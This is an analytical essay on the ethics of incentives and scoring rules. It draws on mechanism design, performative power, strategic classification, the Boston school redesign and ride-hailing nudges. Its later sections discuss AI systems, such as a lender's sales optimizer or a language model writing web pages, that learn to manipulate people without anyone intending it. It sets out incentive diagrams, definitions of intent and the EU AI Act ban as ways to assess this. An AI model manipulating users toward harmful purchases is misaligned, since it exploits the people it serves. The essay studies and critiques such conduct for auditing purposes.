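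Grant's definition of an incentive is narrower than the everyday one. It covers an extra benefit, neither deserved nor a natural result of the action, that someone offers to change what a person would otherwise choose. It excludes ordinary wages, a restriction the reviewer finds needless, but it is useful for scoring rules. A lender that gives savings the weight its repayment records support is only scoring people. If it raises the weight further so that more people will save, the increase is an incentive in Grant's sense, and the lender owes some justification for it.

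One objection is that the "legitimate purpose" standard is circular, because people must already know which purposes are legitimate before they can use it to judge whether an incentive is. The lender might say that profit is a legitimate purpose for a business. Times Higher Education's *Strings Attached*, another review of the book, quotes a fuller wording in which the purpose must be "rationally defensible". That helps a little, because the designer must at least state a purpose and argue for it.

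The plea-bargaining example suggests a better reply, which is to compare the incentive with the institution's purpose. People accept credit scoring because lenders need to estimate who will repay. Giving savings more weight serves that purpose if saving helps people repay, but selling a useless product to people who need credit does not. This reply won't settle cases where people disagree about the institution's purpose, but few people would defend selling useless products as a purpose of credit scoring.

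So the savings incentive meets the purpose standard and the commission lender fails it. Voluntariness depends on the applicant's alternatives, so the result could be the same for both lenders. The character standard is the hardest to apply. A savings incentive might start a good habit, or it might teach people to save only until the loan comes through. The commission lender also gives its staff a reason to get used to selling people things they don't need. These concerns are reasonable, but an auditor would struggle to measure them, and the Cato reviewer doubts that bad effects always count against an incentive. He says that if paid pupils cheat, only the cheating is unethical.

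### What mechanism design guarantees

Economists who design auctions and school admissions have more exact standards. They call a set of rules that turns people's reports or choices into outcomes a mechanism. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains that a mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if it is in people's interest to report their true preferences, and *strategy-proof* if that holds whatever anybody else does. A mechanism is *individually rational* if nobody expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out:

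value of taking part ≥ value of staying out

Incentive compatibility protects honest people from losing out to cunning ones. It implies nothing about the designer's purpose, since a seller can run an incentive-compatible auction just to maximize revenue. Individual rationality looks more like consent, because people who would lose by taking part can stay away. But the worse it is to stay away, the less protection it gives.

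Suppose the applicant needs the loan to repair the car she drives to work, and the loan is worth $2,000 more to her than going without it. If the lender makes her spend $200 on the cosmetic feature, she is still $1,800 better off, so the condition holds. It would also hold if the lender demanded $1,900. If another lender offered her a loan worth $1,950 with no such purchase, she would reject any demand above $50. The more she would suffer without a loan, the more a lender can take from her while still meeting the condition.

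The philosopher Debra Satz makes the same point about a desperately poor person who sells something at a very low price. The sale may leave the seller better off, but it is still troubling that she accepted only because of her circumstances. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, quotes Satz and adds that such a sale is hard to object to using standard welfare economics, because the seller's agreement is evidence that she gains. He suggests that designers might restrict some transactions when people's alternatives are bad enough, or insure people against having such bad alternatives.

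The best argument against banning a bad deal is that people can end up without any deal. If the lender earned nothing from the loan itself, forbidding the required $200 purchase might end the lending, and the applicant would lose $1,800. If the interest already makes the loan profitable, the lender would probably continue lending and the applicant would keep the $200. An auditor should therefore find out whether the lender would offer the loan without requiring the purchase.

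### When refusal is a real option

*Performative power*, the measure mentioned earlier of how far a designer can change people's behaviour, helps to show when people can refuse. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as:

P = the largest value, over all rules f the firm could use, of the average over people u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here z(u) is a person's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm switched to rule f, and dist is the investigator's chosen measure of change. E is the average over chance. If one available rule would change applicants' spending by $30 on average and another by $80, and no rule would change it more, the lender's performative power is $80. An investigator can estimate it without defining the market or knowing the firm's objective.

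For strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues derive a limit on this power:

P ≤ 2 × L × surplus

The surplus is how much more the firm's service is worth to people than their best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. L converts the cost of a change into the chosen measure of distance, and equals 1 if the investigator measures changes by their cost. The surplus is doubled because the current rule may already have moved a person as far as the surplus allows, and a new rule could move her equally far in another direction. With the $1,950 loan available elsewhere, the surplus in the example is $50, so the limit is $100. With no other loan, the limit is $4,000.

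Personalisation gives a firm more power. A firm that sets a separate rule for each person can push everyone as far as they will go, while an ordinary cutoff puts the most pressure on people who can only just manage to reach it. Competition reduces that power. Hardt and colleagues model two firms that offer identical services, won't run at a loss and each set a single cutoff. In equilibrium, neither firm has any performative power.

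Applicants may still have to spend money or effort to meet the cutoff that both firms use. Zero power means only that neither firm can move people further by changing its own rule. If the firms colluded, they could regain the power of a monopoly. An auditor should therefore look at the industry as well as the firm. An applicant who can choose among ten lenders has no real way to refuse the cosmetic feature if all ten buy their scores from the same bureau.

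An experiment on online search shows that high performative power doesn't always mean people are trapped. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box. To estimate how much such changes matter, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, had 85 volunteers install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. The extension collected 45,625 usable clicks over five months, nearly all on Google.

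The result that Google ranked first normally got 43% of the clicks. When the extension swapped it with the next result, it got 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. A drop of two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the combination of ads, boxes and a drop of one place cut its clicks by 66%, although these searches made up only 3.2% of the data. The volunteers may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them personally, but the Commission reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places.

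Those volunteers could have scrolled down or used another search engine for free. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues attribute this kind of power to how results are displayed, people's limited capacity to process information, and trust in the platform. An auditor can therefore conclude from a high value of P that a designer can influence people, but she still has to find out whether they lack alternatives or just don't look for them. For the car owner, the $2,000 surplus makes refusal unrealistic.

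### Rules that work only while hidden

People can't really accept a rule if they can't find out what it rewards, so publicity seems a natural requirement. A good test is whether the designer could publicly describe what it hides and why, and still expect the people affected to go along with it. For example, exams stop working if students see the questions in advance, but a school can announce that it keeps the questions secret and explain why, and students can accept that policy. This test is better than a crude application of Kant's strict version of publicity, on which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. Applied that way to scoring rules, Kant's version would forbid too much, including secret exam questions, which nobody thinks make exams illegitimate.

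The usual defence against gaming is to keep the rules secret, but this is hard to do. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected people's credit data to work out the secret formula of the country's main credit-scoring firm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who learn about a hidden rule from examples, such as their friends' results. It defines the *price of opacity* as the designer's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it.

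Secrecy can hurt a lender badly even when applicants guess its rule well. Suppose the cutoff is 700, applicants believe it is 695, and each of them is willing to raise a score by up to 100 points. Few people start out between 695 and 699, where the guess and the rule disagree. But everyone who starts between 600 and 694 and tries to qualify stops at 695, and the lender rejects them all. Had they known the rule, they would have raised their scores to 700 and been accepted. Some of them are creditworthy, and a lender that set its cutoff expecting them to reach it loses their business. Ghalme and colleagues also found, using records of loan requests and simulated responses, that secrecy can do disproportionate harm to people with few social connections. Secrecy can also help the designer when people's wrong guesses happen to correct the designer's own errors, so their result is a reason to doubt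 secrecy but doesn't prove that openness is always better.

A designer can also disclose part of a rule. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which releasing truthful but incomplete information raises accuracy from 55% to 100%. People's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility, and raising a score by 1 subtracts 1. The designer sets the cutoff at 2. If everybody knows this, everyone from 1 upwards raises their score to 2, including the 45% of the population who score between 1 and 1.9 and aren't qualified.

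Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the designer truthfully confirms only that it is one of the two, which they already believed. Someone at 1.95 pays 0.05 to be certain of acceptance. Someone at 1.85 would have to pay 0.15 to raise her chance from 90% to 100%, so she stays put and the designer correctly rejects her. The accuracy is perfect, but it doesn't measure what people pay. Everyone between 0.9 and 1.8, or 45% of the population, pays to reach 1.8 because a 90% chance looks worth it, and the designer rejects them all.

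This scheme fails the publicity test, because a designer could hardly announce that it is letting people think 1.8 is probably enough so that they will spend their money and be turned away. Accuracy is a respectable aim, but the people who pay for it would have no reason to agree to the scheme.

Other kinds of partial disclosure do much better. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that tells applicants its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. The policy still works when announced openly, because candidates who know only one of the subjects can't count on passing. In the model, people make an effort only if it guarantees acceptance under every rule the designer has said it might use. Some of them do more than the real rule requires, but nobody who makes the effort is rejected.

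Hikri and Rosenfeld train the rule and the uncertainty around it together. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a fully disclosed rule to 99.2% when people knew only that it was one of three. On another, the burden on qualified people first fell as the designer named more possible rules, then rose moderately. This suggests that a regulator might do best to limit the ambiguity without banning it. But the conclusion depends on how cautious people are. If they gamble on favourable odds, as in the example from Cohen and colleagues, the same announcement could lead many of them to take on a burden and gain nothing.

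It is even possible to keep the whole rule secret and prove that it has certain properties. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The designer commits to a hidden mechanism, proves that it is individually rational and incentive-compatible, and later proves that it followed the mechanism. Nobody has to trust a go-between. (Goethe once relied on his lawyer to keep a reserve price secret from a publisher, and the lawyer leaked it.)

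The proof protects people by stopping the designer from quietly changing the rules. But the designer can still hide whether the mechanism was built to maximise welfare or revenue, so people can't judge its purpose. The method can prove other properties too. A regulator could ask the lender to prove, for example, that features with no bearing on repayment have no weight, though somebody would still have to decide which properties matter.

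A proof is also of limited use to people who can't follow it. Li stresses that participants have to see for themselves that a mechanism is safe, partly because designers' assurances can be wrong. The clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to hospitals once wrongly told them that ranking hospitals truthfully was in their interest, and Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were honest mistakes. The clearinghouse has since fixed its algorithm and tells applicants to rank truthfully, yet 17% said in a survey that they hadn't.

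Auctions show how much the format matters. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best to bid what the item is worth to them. In an ordinary rising-price auction, they do best to stay in until the price reaches that value. The two formats are equivalent in theory, but in a 1987 laboratory experiment that Li describes, the final price matched the theory in 76% of the rising-price auctions and no more than 20% of the sealed-bid ones. Somebody who values an item at $40 can easily see that staying in at $30 does her no harm. To see that she shouldn't write down $50 in a sealed bid, she has to think through what everyone else might have written. For the lender, the equivalent of the rising-price auction might be a binding promise to approve the applicant if she saves $125.

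### Boston's schools

Boston used to assign children to public schools by a rule that was publicly known but still surprised some families. Families ranked schools in order of preference. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, using priorities such as living nearby or having a sibling there, and those places were final. Schools with seats left then considered children who had ranked them second. A family that ranked a popular school first and was not admitted could find that its next choice was already full.

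Suppose Ana's family prefers Park, then Hill, then Dale, and each school has one place left. Ben has higher priority than Ana at Park, and Ana has higher priority than Cara at Hill. Ana and Ben rank Park first, and Cara ranks Hill first. Park takes Ben, Hill takes Cara, and Ana goes to Dale, her last choice. If her family had falsely ranked Hill first, Hill would have taken her instead of Cara. Families who understood this could avoid wasting their first choice on a school they were unlikely to get, while families who ranked schools honestly could end up at one they liked less.

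In 2005 the city decided to switch to deferred acceptance, in which places stay provisional until the end. Park turns Ana down, she applies to Hill, and Hill gives her Cara's provisional place because Ana has higher priority. Applying to Park first doesn't hurt her chances at Hill. Li cites this kind of change as a way for simplicity to remove the advantage that people who are good at strategy have over people who aren't. No family needs inside knowledge to use the new system well, though families who gained from others' mistakes under the old one may do worse.

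In *The normative gap* (2019), the economist Zoë Hitzig uses Boston to criticise mechanism design as a possible "technology of depoliticization". She argues that a design can implement an elaborate theory of justice suited to an ideal world while policymakers are trying to deal with the injustices of the actual one. The technical goals then diverge from the public ones, and people may find it harder to object on moral grounds.

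This matters in Boston, where a federal court found in 1974 that the city had deliberately segregated its schools. Deferred acceptance applies whatever priorities the city sets. It can guarantee that no child loses a place to someone with lower priority, but it can't be used to decide whether living near a good school should give a child priority when neighbourhoods are themselves segregated. Explaining strategy-proofness to a parent who asks that question doesn't answer it.

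In a 2017 paper, Li proposes a division of labour that might meet the criticism. Designers would work out precisely what different ideas of fairness require and which of them conflict, and policymakers and the public would make the final judgement. For example, no school assignment system can guarantee both that no child is passed over for someone with lower priority and that no students could be made better off without hurting others. Knowing this helps people who are debating school assignment. The disagreement with Hitzig is about whether officials and parents really get to make the judgement once experts have written the options in the experts' own terms. The old rule didn't support much democratic debate either, since many families didn't understand it. The redesign made individual choices safer but gave families no more say over the priorities.

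### Influence that nobody can avoid

Designers sometimes answer such criticism by saying that influence is unavoidable. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized this argument in their work on *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without banning options or greatly changing their costs. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front, and a pension scheme needs a rule for employees who never fill in the form. Search results have to come in some order, and in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiment, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average.

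The argument works against anyone who demands that designers have no influence at all. But as Noggle's reply to Riker showed, having to choose doesn't make every choice legitimate. People in a crowded station can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse pushing someone on purpose. Although Google had to put something at the top of the page, it didn't have to put its own shopping service there and move its rivals down.

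A defender of nudges could reply that once a designer knows the effects of each arrangement, choosing at random is also a deliberate choice, and often a worse one. If putting fruit at the front leads people to eat better, a cafeteria that ignores this doesn't help anyone. This seems right, but it means the designer must justify the arrangement they choose, so Grant's question about purpose comes up again.

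### Drivers who want to go home

Ride-hailing companies use incentives that are open but hard to judge. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber drivers who tried to log off might see a message showing how close they were to an earnings target, such as $10 short of $330. Uber replied that drivers could stop work whenever they wanted by tapping a button.

An ordinary bonus offers a comparison with that message. A company might offer drivers $60 for completing 40 trips by Sunday. The terms are clear, and the money gives a tired driver who has done 38 a reason to continue. The bonus also serves a recognisable purpose, since passengers want cars to be available. Whether she can comfortably refuse it depends on her alternatives, as it did for the loan applicant. A driver with another job can go home, while one with a car payment due tomorrow may feel that she can't.

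The $330 target is different because nothing happens when she reaches it. The message doesn't change what she would earn for the next trip. The company shows her both the number and the button, so the influence is largely open. Telling her that the target is arbitrary might not help much, because many people find it hard to stop just short of a round number even when they know it means nothing. An auditor who checked only for openness would probably approve the message, but one who treats manipulation as a form of pressure might well object to it.

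The message also leaves out how the company chose the target and the timing. If every driver sees the next multiple of $10, the pressure is mild and drivers can easily learn to ignore it. If a model picks whichever target will keep a particular driver on the road longest, the company is using the personalisation that raises performative power, and she can't tell from the screen. The company's records would show which method it uses, and whether drivers who have already worked ten hours get the message more often than drivers who have just started.

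## Judging systems whose manipulative tactics nobody intended

An auditor may find that a program, not a person, picks the ride-hailing company's earnings targets. The program tries different targets and timings, measures how long drivers stay on the road, and keeps the ones that lengthen their shifts.

The lender could do the same with the page that explains its score. Suppose a language model writes hundreds of versions of the page, and a program shows each version to 1,000 applicants and records how many buy the cosmetic feature. A version that gives the cost of each route in dollars sells the feature to 50 applicants. Another version, which includes the fact that nine in ten approved customers have the feature, sells it to 300. The statement is true, because careful customers happened to have the feature in the past, but it leads people to think the feature is the sensible way to get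 a loan. The program keeps that version, though no employee wrote or chose it and perhaps nobody at the company has read it.

On most accounts of manipulation, an employee who chooses wording because it misleads people acts wrongly. Philosophers disagree about how to judge the same wording when an optimizer finds it. The question is practical because trained systems have learned such tactics in experiments.

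### Does manipulation need an intention?

The simplest answer is that manipulation does not require intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Kate Manne that gives this some support. Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, and it seems right to call this a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. But Joan and the children still have wants that explain what they do. If manipulation does not require even such wants, it includes accidents. A software fault that hid the savings option for a day would have manipulated everyone who bought the cosmetic feature as a result.

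Someone could instead hold that manipulation requires intention, so the program isn't manipulating anyone. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but it gives the lender an odd advantage, because the lender would stop manipulating its applicants by replacing an employee with a program, even though they would still read the same words and lose the same money.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk avoids this result by starting from the person who is influenced. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg, and argues that the same thing would be wrong with Othello's belief about his wife. On this account, people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can be part of an injustice without having any intentions. The auditor would have to identify the injustice, such as a failure to give applicants the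 honest explanation they were owed. Flirting and friendly nudges are awkward for this account, because they can be manipulative without seeming unjust. Klenk replies that the injustice may be trivial, but then an auditor who learns that someone was manipulated still knows little about how much it matters.

Jessica Pepp and her co-authors take a compromise position, holding that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but that machines can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm similarly writes of "manipulation-like" influences. The distinction fits the way people talk, but it doesn't help a regulator enforce a ban on manipulation, because she still has to decide whether the looser sense counts.

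### Indifference to reasons

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence directed at some goal by a method that the influencer did not choose for the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. This definition suits optimizers unusually well because the goal can be a function rather than anybody's intention. For example, a website that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping subscribers. The definition excludes the software fault, which has no function, but includes the lender's program, which exists to raise sales and kept the "nine in ten" wording only because that wording raised them.

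Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a draft of an earlier version of the view, proposes testing whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one used had not revealed reasons to the target. A careful adviser would have, but the lender's program would keep any wording that sold equally well, however little applicants learned from it. The test doesn't require dispassionate argument, because a picture or a display of emotion can also help people see their reasons.

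However, the test gives a strange result if the dollar version sells best. The program would then keep that version for its sales, so it would count as manipulating applicants even though it tells them exactly what they need to know. Klenk accepts this kind of result for people. On his view, a politician who gives voters sound arguments about the environment is manipulating them if she doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they win votes. If the same view were applied to software, almost every program that tests page designs against sales would count as manipulative. Klenk lists the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative among the problems he has yet to solve.

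Indifference is therefore better as a warning sign than as proof of manipulation. It identifies systems that would mislead people if doing so helped them meet their objective, and the auditor can then check whether the system in question does mislead people.

### The careless designer

Marcia Baron's standard for manipulation falls between indifference and a plan to mislead. She thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator need not be aware of having this intention. A program can't be reckless in the way a person can, but the people who run it can be. Some philosophers would call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

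In criminal law, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person may be unaware of the risk but ought to have known about it. By these definitions, a manager who heard that applicants were misreading the page and left the program running was reckless, whereas one who never thought to ask was at most negligent.

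Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this into a calculation. Someone's blame for a bad outcome depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been under an alternative, and on how costly the alternative was:

blame = (reduction in the chance of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

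N is larger than any of the costs, and raising it makes cost less of an excuse. Suppose everyone who bought the cosmetic feature bought it by mistake. The "nine in ten" page then misled 30% of applicants, and the dollar page would have misled 5%, a reduction of 25 percentage points, or 0.25. If testing pages for comprehension would have cost $20,000 and N is $100,000, the lender's blame relative to this alternative is 0.25 × (100,000 − 20,000)/100,000, or 0.2. The formula takes the highest such result over all the alternatives the lender had.

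An auditor can judge a lender that never tested its pages by the probabilities the lender should have had, even if it believed in different ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor this way if he honestly thought a drug was safe because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it.

She should be careful about what she counts as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that choice partly to whoever builds the model, but lost profit from people's mistakes seems a bad candidate. If the lender could add $60,000 of lost sales to its $20,000 of testing, its blame would fall to 0.05, and the more it earned from people's mistakes, the less blame it would bear.

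Courts have already had to consider a programmer's state of mind when judging what a program did. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Ashton describes, a trading program made cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. Its programmer had set that price months earlier as a fallback for a market with no data. The court asked whether he had known that only somebody making a mistake would accept the price, and had designed the program to take advantage. The exchange couldn't establish this, so the court rejected its argument that the mistake made the contracts void. The court relied on the program being deterministic. Programs that learn may need different treatment, since a programmer who never saw the "nine in ten" wording couldn't have known about it.

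A designer can take every reasonable precaution and still deploy a system that finds a misleading tactic nobody thought to test for. It therefore seems best to ask whether applicants were manipulated separately from who is to blame. Whether the system works through people's mistakes depends on what it does to them, which the informed-response comparison can help to measure. Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, so a designer who reads the auditor's findings and leaves the system running can no longer plead ignorance.

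### Four things to measure

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, analyse manipulation along four axes. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has *intent* if its behaviour looks like the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective, rather than an accident. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is the damage the influence does to them. Carroll and colleagues state that their definition of intent implies nothing about a machine's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

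They don't combine the axes into a definition, because each causes problems. A definition without intent, for example, would include a system that randomly tried a harmful tactic once while exploring its options. They think covertness is probably necessary, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Nagging is a problem for this division because it is neither hidden nor coercive in any ordinary sense.

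Asking people whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may be wrong and some will say yes just because the question suggests it. Carroll and colleagues propose using people's understanding of the system as a proxy. The lender could ask applicants how many points they would get for spending $100 on the cosmetic feature. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the answer is half a point, and an applicant who answers one point has misunderstood the rule, whatever she says about being influenced.

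Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the result can depend on the comparison chosen. The applicant who spends $100 on the cosmetic feature and is refused has lost $100 compared with never having met the lender. Compared with an applicant who read the dollar version, put $125 into savings and got a loan worth $2,000 to her, the first applicant is $1,975 worse off, even if the $125 counts as a cost. Choosing a comparison is harder for recommender systems. Some researchers estimate how users' preferences would have shifted without the recommender, but they have to decide whether the alternative is, for example, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

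Incentive and intent are harder to measure by asking anybody, but both have formal definitions that an auditor can apply to the design.

### Drawing the lender's incentives

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of what affects what, with separate symbols for the system's decision, its reward and everything in between. For a lender that trains its weights to maximise sales of the cosmetic feature, the most important part is a single chain:

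weights → what the applicant believes about the weights → what she buys → sales income

Two more arrows run to her score, one from the weights and one from her purchases, and another runs from her score to the lender's decision on the loan. No arrow runs from that decision to sales income, because this lender's objective does not include its loans.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Pick something in the diagram, such as the applicant's purchases, and call it X. Suppose the system could use its decision to influence X separately from everything else that the decision affects. If that would change its expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X:

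E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward when the system makes its best decision, and X_d is the value X would have taken under some other decision d. The condition must hold for every best policy the system could follow.

In the earlier example of the misperceiving applicants, the sales-maximising lender's best weight on savings was about 0.91, at which an applicant spent $137 on the cosmetic feature. At a weight of 0.8, she spent $100. If the weight stayed at 0.91 but she bought what she would have bought at 0.8, the lender's income would fall from $137 to $100. Because these amounts differ, the lender's system has an incentive to control her purchases. The same calculation works for her beliefs about the weights.

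Everitt and colleagues prove that an auditor can rule out such incentives from a diagram, without any numbers. A system can have an instrumental control incentive on X only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the reward through X. If no such path runs through the applicant, the system has no incentive to control her. If one does, the system may have that incentive, but the diagram alone can't show whether it does, because that depends on the numbers.

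Honest systems often can't be cleared this way. The lender that rewards saving because savers repay has a path from its weights through the applicant's savings to its profit. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve learning. The program needs an incentive to change what students believe in order to be useful.

The method also ignores side effects, as Everitt and colleagues note. The sales-maximising lender's choice of weights gets the applicant refused, but refusing her earns the lender nothing, so the system has no control incentive on the outcome that hurts her most. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the auditor has to know the causal relationships before drawing it.

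A more practical problem is deciding how much of the process to include in the diagram. Suppose the lender trains its weights only for accuracy, but its managers retrain several times a year and keep whichever version brings in the most revenue. Their selection creates a path to sales that the training code lacks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated tuning of recommender systems could similarly push towards manipulative strategies, even if each training run uses only short-term measures. An auditor's diagram should therefore include the people who choose between versions.

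### Why an incentive is not enough

A system can have an incentive and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons: limited data, too little training, low capacity and getting stuck at a local optimum. The invented lender's hard thresholds had much the same effect as a local optimum, because they left training with no direction in which to move.

A language model may also use manipulative phrases because it learned to imitate text that contained them, even if nothing in its reward favours manipulation.

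To find out whether a system reliably acts on its incentive, an auditor can change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. Carroll and colleagues take this idea from Zachary Kenton and others, who define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the lender's case, the auditor could replace the misperceiving applicants in the response model with ones who see the weights correctly, and then retrain. The savings weight that maximizes sales would drop from about 0.91 to about 0.71. At that weight, a point costs $141 through savings and $138 through the cosmetic feature, so even applicants who see the weights correctly would spend $138 on the feature.

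Retraining has changed the rule greatly but left sales almost the same. This is strong evidence that the original weight was not an accident. It also shows that the system exploited people's errors only because that was the most profitable option when applicants made them.

### Can a training run intend something?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention for any agent with beliefs about causes and preferences over outcomes. An agent intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to be at least as good as every alternative. It intends to *affect* something if some alternative would have been at least as good had that thing already been fixed at the value the action would give it. For example, a man plants a bomb to kill the cousin who stands between him and an inheritance. If the cousin were certain to die anyway, the man wouldn't plant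 the bomb, so he intended the death. He would have planted it whether or not it harmed the cousin's lunch guest, so he didn't intend to harm her.

The finished scoring rule can't meet this definition because it is only a list of weights. The training run that produced it comes much closer to meeting it. Its response model serves as its beliefs, its objective serves as its preferences, and the weights it could have produced are its alternatives.

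If the applicant were going to spend $137 on the cosmetic feature whatever the lender did, leaving the weight at 0.8 would have been just as good as the 0.91 the run settled on. The definition therefore counts the effect on her purchases as intended. It also counts the effect on her belief as intended, because if her mistaken belief about the weights were fixed at what 0.91 produces, she would again spend $137 and 0.8 would again have been just as good. If her refusal were fixed, however, 0.91 would still bring in $37 more than 0.8, so the definition treats the refusal as a side effect.

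The law doesn't accept as an excuse that the belief was only a means to the sale. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

Side effects can count as intended too. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and English courts have accepted it as sufficient for murder. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds the idea to formal definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, without requiring knowledge of what the actor was trying to maximise. A finding of oblique intent against the lender would depend on whether its training run predicted that applicants would be refused.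 It did if the response model calculated their new scores, but not if it calculated only their purchases, so a designer could avoid such a finding by leaving the scores out.

Ashton's basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, has four conditions: the system must have other actions available, be able to observe whether the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from the result. The training run meets the first and last conditions. It also meets the foresight condition, because it contains a model that predicts purchases. Whether it meets the observation condition depends on whether simulated purchases count or sales records from real applicants are required.

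The program that chose the "nine in ten" wording does worse, although it tracks real sales. It tries each version and keeps the one with the highest sales, without predicting what any wording will do, so it may fail the foresight condition. Ashton notes that some reinforcement learning systems have likewise reached superhuman skill at games without explicitly predicting the results of their moves.

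This is a good reason not to require machine intent for manipulation. If intent were required, a lender could avoid the charge by switching from a system that predicts people's mistakes to one that finds them by trial and error, and its applicants would be no better off. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has a similar gap. Because it requires an intended action to be at least as good as every alternative, a training run that stopped slightly short of the best weights would, strictly, not count as intending anything.

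The definitions are more useful for finding evidence about the people who design a system. A judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see his intent, but an auditor can inspect a training run. If the run contains a prediction that applicants will pay $100 and be refused, the designer needs to explain it.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems whether or not anybody planned the manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), adopted in 2024 and applicable since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have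 taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

If the lender's program counts as an AI system under the Act, the first dispute would be about its *technique*. The "nine in ten" wording is in plain view, so it isn't subliminal in the narrow sense of a stimulus that people can't perceive. Whether it is "purposefully manipulative" depends on what "purposefully" means. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) studied a European Parliament draft with nearly the same wording. They suggest reading the phrase through incentive, intent and covertness, and use Ashton's four conditions for intent. On that reading, the lender's program might not count as purposefully manipulative, because it foresees nothing.

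The official reading is stricter. The Act's preamble states that a company need not have intended significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, also include manipulative techniques that a system learns in training without anyone intending it. This reading seems better because the article itself covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

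The requirement of an *impaired decision* resembles the informed-response comparison. Applicants who would have saved if they had understood the weights made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision needs comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. The "nine in ten" page gives accurate information but fails on comprehension. Freedom from manipulation is of little use as a condition here, because the article is supposed to determine what manipulation is. A notice that an AI wrote the page probably wouldn't excuse the lender. Krook (2025), writing about therapy chatbots in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to evidence that such labels can even deepen people's trust.

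The case would probably depend on whether the harm is *significant*. Under the AI Act's preamble, significant harm includes important damage to people's financial interests and harm that builds up over time. Losing $100 may not be enough, but losing a loan that would have paid to repair the car someone drives to work might be, so the choice of comparison discussed above could decide the case. If the harm is too small for the AI Act, the wording may still break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

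The lender that earns a commission on the cosmetic feature and publishes everything is unlikely to violate this ban, because its applicants can still make an informed decision.

Article 5(1)(b) might cover the lender's system. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't mention informed decisions. It still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. If the system singled out people in extreme poverty and made them buy the feature, an auditor could reasonably argue that the ban applies. The lender would answer that an openly stated condition doesn't distort anyone's behaviour. An applicant who merely needs a car is unlikely to qualify as vulnerable.

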